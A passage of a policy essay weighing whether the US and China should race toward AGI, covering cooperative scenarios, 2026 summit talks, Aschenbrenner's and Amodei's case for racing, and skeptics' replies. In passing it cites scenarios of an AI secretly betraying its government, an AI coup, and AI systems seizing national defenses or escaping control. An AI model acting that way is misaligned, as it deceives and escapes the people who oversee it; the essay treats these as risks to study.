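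*AI 2027* (2025), a story by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has an alternative ending in which the leading American company slows its AI development without a negotiated agreement. The US government concentrates the country's computing power in that company, which uses its lead over China to rebuild its AI more safely. The two countries make a treaty later, when both have superhuman AI. Under the treaty, they gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only treaty-compliant AI.

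The deal is the most detailed scheme for enforcing a limit in these stories, and controlling the hardware is a serious idea. But the deal comes after the race, superhuman systems design much of it, and China's own AI secretly betrays the Chinese government during the bargaining. A government that wanted to avoid the race would learn little from it about how to begin.

### Futures that hold the technology back

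States could also restrain themselves without stopping AI. In a safety-limited future, people limit AI's capabilities or autonomy for safety. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for RAND, estimates what one such future would cost.

Sytsma compares two simplified economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, specialized AI systems help people work. In Agent World, AI agents perform tasks on their own at least as well as people do, and can copy themselves. In his model, research and investment within the economy drive growth, and computing power can become additional workers. He runs the model many times with different values for unknown quantities, such as the computing power needed to produce an agent.

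On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and by 2045 its economy is about 3.6 times as large. A few extreme results seem to account for much of this gap. In some simulations Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger, but the median difference in growth is only 2.6 points. A steady difference of that size would leave Agent World roughly two-thirds larger after 20 years, which is still a lot to give up. The largest gains come when AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, and partial automation produces much smaller ones.

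Sytsma also estimates that Tool World would be the better choice if the benefits missing from his model, such as safety and stability, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's gross domestic product, depending on how averse to risk society is. If losing control of autonomous AI cost the equivalent of 50 years of output, for example, Tool World would have to remove a risk of about 2 to 6 percent to be worth choosing. People would therefore choose tools if they put the risk at one in ten, but agents if they put it at one in a thousand.

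The cost of restraint could be lower than estimated because Sytsma assumes that Agent World has solved its safety problems and has no major transition costs. If those problems would have caused disasters or delays, a country loses less by staying out. Sytsma also treats both worlds as hypothetical economies without rivals. If the United States kept to tools while China built agents, the difference in growth would become a difference in power. The estimated cost of restraint is therefore also a rough measure of the temptation to cheat. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds a similar problem in a game between the two countries. Mutual cooperation produces the most growth, but both countries choose sabotage when they play only once.

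The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, describes a safety-limited world more hopefully in the Tool AI pathway of its *AI Pathways* (2025). The pathway imagines a society in 2035 that has chosen powerful AI tools under human direction over highly autonomous general systems, and still benefits greatly from them. The story is useful because growth figures alone cannot show whether people would like living in such a world. Getting everyone to make the same choice is difficult, however. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's Rogue ASI scenario, some of the careful companies stay safe by never combining superintelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, but they lose because nothing limits their competitors.

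### Is cooperation too improbable to include?

The obvious defense of these omissions is that rivals are unlikely to restrain themselves, so planners should spend their time on other things. The experts RAND interviewed largely shared this doubt. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote in June that there was "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Contributors to the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues found traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and looked for substitutes, including an "AI cartel". *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that an agreement would be harmful even if it were possible.

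Improbability is a weak reason for RAND to leave out a future, because Pavel and colleagues chose their futures for impact, not probability. They include a coup by AI systems, though they call one route to it "highly speculative". A treaty that kept the United States and China from building AGI for 20 years would change world politics at least as much as their Authoritarian Advantage future. Improbability is also a weak reason for Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who devote two scenarios to a controllable superintelligence that they consider highly unlikely.

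A better defense is that scenario sets exist to prepare officials for trouble, which a working treaty would not be. Yet RAND includes two futures that favor the United States, presumably because officials need to know what would bring them about. They would need to know the same about a treaty. Inspectors take years to train, and engineers would have to develop ways to monitor data centers before diplomats could promise to use them. If an accident suddenly made leaders willing to sign, they could sign only what experts had already worked out. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make this argument about policy in general, pointing out that the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine quickly changed what was politically possible.

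Scenario writers could include a cooperative future without predicting it, and they could have the cooperation fail as long as they explained why. In the Corked Bottle, the explanation is only an outline. Both powers cheat because AGI is valuable and verification is patchy, but Pavel and colleagues do not say whether better monitoring would have changed the result.

### What a serious cooperative scenario must specify

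To make a cooperative future as useful to planners as the racing ones, its writers would have to settle at least five things:

1. The trigger. Something has to make both governments want a limit at the same time. An accident in one country might do it, but the other country might instead see a chance to pull ahead.
2. The limits. The treaty has to name what the parties may not do in terms they can measure. Computing power is easier to count than ability, because developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it. A fixed cap on computing power would also weaken as researchers found more efficient methods.
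3. Verification. The writers should say what inspectors can see and how they would look for data centers that a government has not declared. In the Corked Bottle, governments watch for breakthroughs and changes in growth. Those signs may appear only after the cheater has the system it wanted.
4. The time needed to break out. Arms controllers use "break-out" for the move from compliance to having the forbidden capability. Suppose a state needs 12 months for this, its rival takes three months to notice and another four to respond. The rival has five months to spare. If the cheater already has the chips and needs only four months, the treaty gives hardly any protection.
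5. The response to cheating. Each side has to believe that the other would act, and that the action would fit the offense. A late declaration of one data center should not lead to the same response as a secret program to build superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that states agree in advance on protocols for limited and predictable sabotage and retaliation, to avoid sudden escalation.

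These choices affect one another. A generous limit gives the parties less reason to cheat but leaves them closer to the forbidden capability, so break-out takes less time and inspectors have to work faster. Weak verification may be enough if break-out takes years. None of the agreements in the scenario sets has enough detail for a planner to work through these trade-offs.

### The Trump-Xi talks of 2026

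The United States and China spent much of 2026 talking about AI. In May, Donald Trump visited Beijing on the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. CNAS reports that he and Xi Jinping discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. They did not agree on any limits. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists in US-China relations were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

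In September, Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit, where the two governments formalized their talks. They established a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese text has "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. The American name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the two governments had not opened negotiations specifically about machines that far outperform humans.

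Trump and Xi also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

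Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The most specific account of what they agreed comes from an interview the next day with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he said that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The first commitment would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

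The official Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

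The United States and China continued to compete around the time of the meeting. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That same week, his Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

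He is right that the two are compatible, which also means the agreement is not mutual restraint in AGI development. It limits how armed forces use AI, and both countries could fully comply while building AGI as fast as they can. Neither government has announced a cap on training, inspections of data centers or a penalty for violations. Even the rule on military use would be hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

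The incident channel may prove more useful. The Corked Bottle begins with an accident, and after a real one, each government would need to learn quickly whether it faced a malfunction or an attack. A working channel could help them do that and give them a place to begin negotiating limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

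## The case for treating AGI as a decisive prize

Scott Bessent wanted American laboratories to keep their lead over China, as governments want for most of their industries. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest account of why AI should be different in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with strength elsewhere, but could not make up for lacking superintelligence, because superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research at once. In his account, AGI matters mainly because it leads to superintelligence.

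### From automated research to a disarmed rival

The argument starts with AI taking over AI research. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, mostly because he expected existing trends to continue. *Situational Awareness* (2024), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's abstract of a talk he gave that September, says computing power and algorithmic efficiency are each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold. To speed this up, AI would only have to master the job of an AI researcher. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, another writer's condensed version of his essay, he expected a few more years of growth to supply enough chips to run as many as 100 million automated researchers.

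Those researchers would make a decade of progress in a single year. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress would make algorithms about 100,000 times more efficient. Aschenbrenner thinks a jump of that size would take AI from human level to superintelligence and give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans in those fields.

The first step looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code. The second step is harder to judge, because researchers also have to run experiments, and 100 million of them would be competing for the same chips.

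In the next step of the argument, the leader uses superintelligence to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the military history of the 20th century compressed into less than ten years, with horses and rifles giving way to tank armies in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Robots would meanwhile automate physical labor, and he finds it plausible that economies could grow by tens of percent a year. If two economies started at equal size and the leader's grew at 30 percent a year while its rival's grew at 3 percent, the leader's would be about ten times larger after a decade, giving it far more weapons as well as better ones.

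Finally, the leader disarms its rivals. Better sensors find the submarines and mobile launchers that hide a country's nuclear missiles. Mouse-sized drones cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons they find, while robot factories build thousands of interceptors for each missile that could still be launched. Critics reply that nuclear deterrence would survive these advances, but Aschenbrenner's argument depends on disarmament because a rival that can still destroy American cities does not have to obey the United States.

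Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. Its forces were dug into prepared positions, and it had at least about as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this result to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave it guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked better at night and in dust storms.

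If superintelligence compresses a century of military research into a decade, each year of lead is worth about ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would then amount to a gap of 20 to 30 years, similar to the one in the Gulf War. A one-year lead, which Aschenbrenner also thinks might be enough, would amount to only about ten.

The 1991 Gulf War shows that armies of similar size can be very unequal in strength. But the coalition already had its weapons in service and crews trained to use them, while a laboratory with a brilliant design would still need someone to build the weapon and train the crews. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's stated aim was to drive it out of Kuwait, not to govern Iraq. Mateusz lists the later American attempt to change Iraq's government as a failure, along with Vietnam and Afghanistan.

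Aschenbrenner argues that a shorter lead could also be decisive, because in a fast intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. He suggests that the superior systems might win before anyone has built a new factory, by shutting down the rival's forces through hacking, threatening its leaders with small drones, or developing new biological weapons. This argument avoids the objection about production, but it relies much more on abilities that nobody has yet seen.

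Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) draws a more extreme comparison than the Gulf War. He imagines a data center holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. A nation three years behind in AI, he writes, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II. The comparison depends on the assumption that the geniuses' designs become equipment within those three years.

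### Who wins and what they do with it

Much of the case rests on what could happen if a dictatorship built AGI first. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a coup. Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace them with machines that always obey, and use AI to watch every citizen for dissent. Such a dictatorship might be the first to last permanently. Aschenbrenner says he values democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system in which people can discover their mistakes.

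Amodei had reached a similar conclusion in October 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do for health, science and poor countries, but he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor democracy by itself. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

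This strategy requires less than Aschenbrenner's. Amodei wanted the democracies to gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", and hoped they could make it durable, though he called the strategy his current guess. For it to work, the coalition must offer terms that China would prefer to catching up, but it does not have to find every Chinese submarine. In June 2026 Amodei still wanted a coalition of democracies to lead, though by the autumn he was also calling for the leading laboratories to slow down. His company, Anthropic, also argued that democracies should lead in its statement on the Paris AI summit, warning that authoritarian countries might use AI to establish global military dominance.

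Mateusz complains that most advocates of racing never explain what the winner should do. That is a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but a two-month lead would leave no time to pause. He proposes that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology.

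He thinks an earlier treaty would fail because of the break-out problem, for which he assumes the most pessimistic numbers. When Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who secretly built more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a cheater gains everything. Any government that took AI seriously enough to fear an accident would also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty.

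A two-year safety margin requires China to stay two years behind, and Aschenbrenner doubted that it would. He thought China could make adequate AI chips with older manufacturing methods. In the previous decade it had also built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected American laboratories to be well ahead in algorithms but so poorly guarded that China could easily steal the important ones, some of which a person could explain in an hour's phone call. The United States would therefore have to lock down its laboratories to create a lasting lead, and his whole plan depended on its doing so.

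Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, calls AGI "the ultimate asymmetric weapon" and says the free world must win the race to it. Yet in the article's opening story, the American lead lasts only about a year. OpenAI reaches AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse engineering. Both countries prosper until 2030, when the American system takes control of the national defenses, the Chinese system responds, and the two systems wreck the technology everyone depends on. Zweibelson wants to show how high the stakes are, but the country that reaches AGI first in the story still loses nearly everything.

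Aschenbrenner and Amodei also have money at stake. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and would benefit from limits on its Chinese competitors. These interests are a good reason to check each step of their argument, but they do not make any step wrong.

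### The wonder weapon

A single capability might be enough for a decisive advantage, even without a century's worth of new weapons. In a February 2025 paper, RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed this possibility first among five problems that AGI creates for national security. Mitre presented the list to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity a month later, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced that its next model could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

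Such a model might produce what Mitre calls a "wonder weapon", for example a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that it permits a "splendid first cyber strike". Nuclear strategists use "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys the enemy's ability to hit back. Here the attacker would disable the enemy's means of retaliating through cyberspace. Mitre warns that this first-mover advantage could upset the military balance in important regions, encourage the weapon's spread and speed up the race.

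Part of this is no longer hypothetical. In his 2026 essay, Amodei points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability he believes could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. A splendid strike is still much harder than finding software vulnerabilities. The attacker would have to reach every important system, including any kept offline, and be sure of this before striking. Even a perfect cyber strike, as Mitre defines it, would leave the enemy with its missiles. Mitre's wonder weapon is therefore a smaller and more plausible prize than Aschenbrenner's.

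Mitre also says only that AGI "might" lead to such a weapon. The second problem on his list is that AGI could gradually change whether armed forces do better by hiding or searching, using a few precise weapons or many cheap ones, and centralizing command or spreading it out. He told the senators that, in those contests, military history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. The other problems are amateurs who use AGI to make dangerous weapons, AGI systems that act outside human control, and the instability that a race itself could cause. Developing AGI first would not solve any of these, and hurrying could make the last two worse.

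### Planning for the dangerous case

Officials can accept most of these doubts and still treat AGI as a decisive prize, because their job is to prepare for disasters, including unlikely ones. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) argues that national-security planners have to predict the future and will fail at it, so they also have to prepare for being wrong.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, apply this way of thinking to AGI using three recent examples. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions spread across the Arab world. The Biden administration hoped for stable relations with Moscow so that it could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. They argue that officials in each case could see many of the forces at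 work but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult form events might take. Mitre and Predd make a similar point about AGI itself. They acknowledge that its timing and effects are uncertain, but think that assuming it won't happen carries an "unacceptable risk" of having no ideas ready when it arrives.

Aschenbrenner applies the same caution to China. He concedes that he does not know what its leadership intends, and the evidence about its aims is disputed, but he still wants Washington to "operate under the assumption" that it will face an all-out Chinese effort. A government can change its mind in a week, but a country that has fallen behind may need years to build the power stations, chip factories and data centers it lacks. If planners wait for proof that China wants the prize, the proof may come too late for them to act.

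This is a strong argument for having a plan. It takes little effort to work out in advance what Washington would do if China announced AGI tomorrow, and it does no harm if the plan is never needed. A race is a much larger commitment, which leaves less time for safety and will probably provoke a reaction from the rival.

A careful government would also worry as much about its own hurried program losing control of a superintelligence as about a hostile state getting one first. Racing may prevent the hostile victory but makes the accident more likely, so the government has to compare the two worst cases.

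### When racing pays

A simple inequality shows what the comparison involves. Racing is worth the risk if

p × d × L > k × M

Here p is the chance that AGI is decisive, d is how much racing reduces the chance that the rival develops AGI first, and L is the loss if the rival wins a decisive prize. On the other side, k is the chance of catastrophe that racing adds, and M is the loss from that catastrophe.

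Suppose a government thinks AGI has only a 10 percent chance of being decisive (p = 0.1). Racing could cut the chance that China is first from 30 percent to 10 percent (d = 0.2). The government puts the loss from a Chinese victory at 100 units and the loss from a catastrophe at 150, because a catastrophe could kill the citizens of every country, whereas most people would survive a defeat. The expected benefit of racing is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100, or 2 units. The government should race if doing so adds 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 1.5 units, but not if it adds 2 points, an expected loss of 3 units.

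The numbers are only illustrative, but in the first case the government should race even though it thinks AGI will probably not be decisive. The planner's defense is therefore hard to dismiss, because showing that the prize is unlikely is not enough to show that racing is a mistake.

They also show how little it takes to reverse the answer. With these values the break-even point for k is about 1.3 percent, and nobody can estimate the added risk of losing control of a future technology that precisely. Changing the other assumptions has large effects too:

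| Assumption | p | d | k | Benefit | Cost | Race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing adds little danger | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Racing adds twice as much | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 | 3 | No |
| A decisive prize is much more likely | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| The rival speeds up in response | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| An intelligence explosion raises both the prize and the danger | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 10 | 10.5 | No |

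Advocates of racing have arguments for a small k. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge one of them, which is that safety researchers may learn most from studying the most capable systems and may eventually need such systems to help with the research. If so, a country that slows down also slows its safety work and gains less protection than it hoped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that well-controlled AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and the inequality leaves out the harm of delaying these benefits. Aschenbrenner would say that a long lead reduces k, since the leader has time to stop and check its work.

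But the two sides of the inequality are linked. An intelligence explosion is the main reason to think AGI would be decisive, so anyone who expects one should raise p. They should also raise k, because Aschenbrenner himself expects extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would quickly become too advanced for people to check easily. In the last row of the table, the government is far more convinced than the first government that AGI would be decisive, yet it has a reason not to race.

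Caution alone therefore cannot settle the matter, because officials can be cautious about different things. One who assumes the worst about China will choose a high p and a high L, while one who assumes the worst about the technology will choose a high k and a high M. To decide between them, a government would need to know how much safer a slower program would be and whether China would speed up in response to an American sprint. If China sped up enough to offset the American effort, d would be zero, and racing would not be worthwhile however valuable the prize.

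## The case that the race framing is unfounded

Weighing a Chinese victory against a loss of control makes sense only if AGI might be decisive and China might get it first. Some critics think neither is likely. In their view, American politicians have mistaken an ordinary, open-ended competition for a race.

### No finish line

The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the broadest version of this argument in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay that the legal website Lawfare published in May ahead of a longer article. They reject the ideas of a recognizable threshold and a lasting lead, and they doubt that AI would bring durable economic or military dominance. They propose that the United States lead by making AI more useful, reliable and safe, instead of pursuing raw capability alone.

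Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they object that a race needs an end. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but countries add military AI capabilities indefinitely. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), policymakers and experts at a meeting in January similarly broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems reason better and act more independently, and do not depend on a single milestone.

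Officials who want to win the race do not agree on what counts as winning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. By Sacks's definition, the United States could win by selling the most chips and software, even if no one built AGI.

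The argument that the race has no finish line is a good reply to the AI Action Plan, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner. His argument depends on a period in which one country is far stronger than another, and such a period can begin without anyone noticing the date. Nobody can name the day British industry overtook China's, but in 1841 a British steam-powered warship was sinking Chinese junks near Canton. The missing finish line is a bigger problem for his plan to pause for safety near the end, because a government that can't tell where the end is won't know when to pause.

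Arbel and Tokson also see three ways to make a victory permanent: conquering the other country, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it forever, or threatening it with annihilation so credibly that it submits. They want politicians who talk of winning to say openly whether they mean any of these. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would answer that the winner could offer its rival a share of the benefits. But if China expected to catch up within a year, it would have little reason to accept permanent limits, so the offer would work only if the winner had a long lead or backed the offer with a threat.

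Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would last long, because knowledge leaks. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when the United States speeds up, China speeds up too. They acknowledge that the leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, which they attribute to industrial capacity, huge investment and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down.

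However, OpenAI was selling o1 to the public. A laboratory that used its best system only for its own research would reveal much less, although spies might still steal the system.

The commercial part of Arbel and Tokson's case is less relevant to security, because a model that makes no money could still find the weak points in an enemy's air defenses. They doubt that one company or country could hold the market for long, since customers switch easily between AI models and a model gains little from having many users. They admit that there are strong arguments on both sides.

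Arbel and Tokson's doubts about self-improvement matter more, because AI that improves itself is the main reason to expect a lasting lead. They argue that such a lead would require exponential growth, whereas technologies usually run into diminishing returns. So far, each further improvement has required developers to multiply their computing power. Arbel and Tokson expect chips, factories and electricity to limit progress, and think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

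This does not settle the question, because even a temporary lead could be decisive, depending on what a country could do with it in the time. Suppose China stays six months behind, and AI in both countries doubles on some measure of capability every six months. American AI is then always twice as good on that measure. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lag becomes a 64-fold gap. If progress then stops, China catches up six months later, but the United States has had far better AI in the meantime.

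### From capability to power

Stokes argues in a study for CNAS that AGI brings power only if it does valuable work at a reasonable cost and the state adopts it. Any of these conditions can fail. An AGI might write perfect maintenance schedules for fighter jets grounded for lack of spare parts. It might translate intercepted messages slightly better than existing software at 50 times the price. Or it might show that an army should close half its bases, but the legislature might refuse.

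Stokes describes limits to all five mechanisms by which he thinks AGI could shift the balance of power, because the debate often "veers into the fantastical". The first mechanism is economic growth. AGI could help with almost everything, but the slowest steps would hold back the rest. A country that could design a better battery every week would still need to mine the lithium, build the factories, and have its power companies connect them to the grid.

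AGI could also give one country more influence over the world's information, since people would increasingly get their news and advice from its systems. That influence would be limited if other countries could choose their supplier, as they can now. Chinese companies release some of the best openly available models, which foreign governments can run on their own computers. Stokes wants Washington to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, which makes sense only if those countries can choose.

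Aschenbrenner relies most on new military capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon and the defense analyst Paul Scharre for the familiar objection that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, four for research and design and six for testing, production and training. If AI makes only the first part ten times faster, the weapon still takes 6.4 years. If AI also halves the time for the rest, it takes 3.4 years. In either case, a country with a one-year lead would lose it before the weapon was ready, unless it could keep its rival from catching up.

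The other two mechanisms could work against the country that gets AGI first. One is a large-scale loss of control, which would probably begin in the country that built the system. Such a loss might not help the rival, though, because an escaped system could spread through networks everywhere. The other is AGI's later effect on politics. If AGI put millions of Americans out of work, the government might spend the next few years dealing with unrest at home while China learned from its mistakes. Stokes recommends programs to cushion these effects, and a government that acted early could avoid some of the damage.

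The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply the argument about slow steps to society as a whole in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organization to study what holds back AI's effects. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. Kapoor and Narayanan had developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

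Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Many skeptics stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether researchers could do some of the testing in computer simulations and whether regulators could work differently. They treat bottlenecks as problems to solve, and think AI's effects could come faster if people solved them.

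If this argument is right, a country might gain more by reforming its hospitals, building permits and military procurement than by reaching AGI a few months earlier, although the argument was not made about rivalry with China.

However, AI laboratories have fewer of these bottlenecks than hospitals. A company that uses AI in its own research needs no clinical trial or government contract, and the employees who have to change their habits built the system themselves. AI already does much of the work there, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be the start of an intelligence explosion. The civilian economy could therefore take 20 years to absorb AI while research inside the laboratories sped up enormously. Hacking could also advance quickly, since an attacker can copy a cyberweapon without building a factory.

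In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI becoming able to outperform people at most tasks. The survey is weak evidence against bottlenecks outside the laboratory, because AI researchers are better placed to judge how soon machines could do AI research than how soon a shipyard could double its output.

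Kapoor and colleagues also question how far automated research has come. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. In their CRUX project, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. The results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better, so the team plans to repeat the test regularly.

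Even if AI were not good at open-ended research, it could greatly speed up a laboratory, because a computer can check the results of much of the work. Engineers can measure whether new code runs faster or a new training method needs fewer chips. Choosing which problem to work on is harder to score, and if people still had to do that, they would limit how fast the laboratory could go. Slow civilian adoption is thus poor evidence that military hacking or AI research will be slow, but it is still a reason to doubt that a laboratory's lead would quickly produce a stronger army.

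### The exception for superintelligence

Near the end of their essay, Arbel and Tokson concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", because a country that had it might find solutions that no human could think of or counter. They argue that deploying such a system before anyone knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue human goals) would be extraordinarily reckless. That may be right, but the advantages may still exist even if pursuing them is dangerous. Their title fits AI that falls short of superintelligence much better than it fits superintelligence.

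In *The Race to What?*, published in September, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, also asked advocates of racing how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics had dropped out of the discussion. He asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

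A modest AGI would leave the ordinary sources of national power in place, so getting it a little earlier is unlikely to be decisive. If a system were strong enough to override them all, its owners might be unable to control it. The best answer from advocates of racing is that some systems could fall in between, such as AI that can disable a rival's defenses but is still under control. Nobody knows how wide that range is, or how long a country would stay in it before its systems became too powerful to control.

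Some skeptics object that superintelligence is too vague to plan for. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. A planner therefore cannot put the chance of superintelligence at zero just because the idea is unclear.

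The more dangerous racing is, the less the critics need to lower the estimated chance that AGI is decisive. In the earlier example, racing cut the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points and added 1 point to the chance of catastrophe. With those numbers, racing is not worthwhile if the chance that AGI is decisive is below 7.5 percent. If racing added only a tenth of a point to the chance of catastrophe, the threshold would be 0.75 percent. The arguments about leaks and bottlenecks might persuade a government that the chance is below 7.5 percent, but they are unlikely to persuade it that the chance is below 0.75 percent.

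### A race with one runner

A government has little reason to hurry toward even a decisive advantage if no other country is pursuing it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, has worked on the race framing for years. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) explored how to describe the rush to build powerful AI in ways that would encourage collaboration.

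In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published as a book chapter in 2026, he argues against the fifth link. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he writes, but the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. The existing race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument at length.

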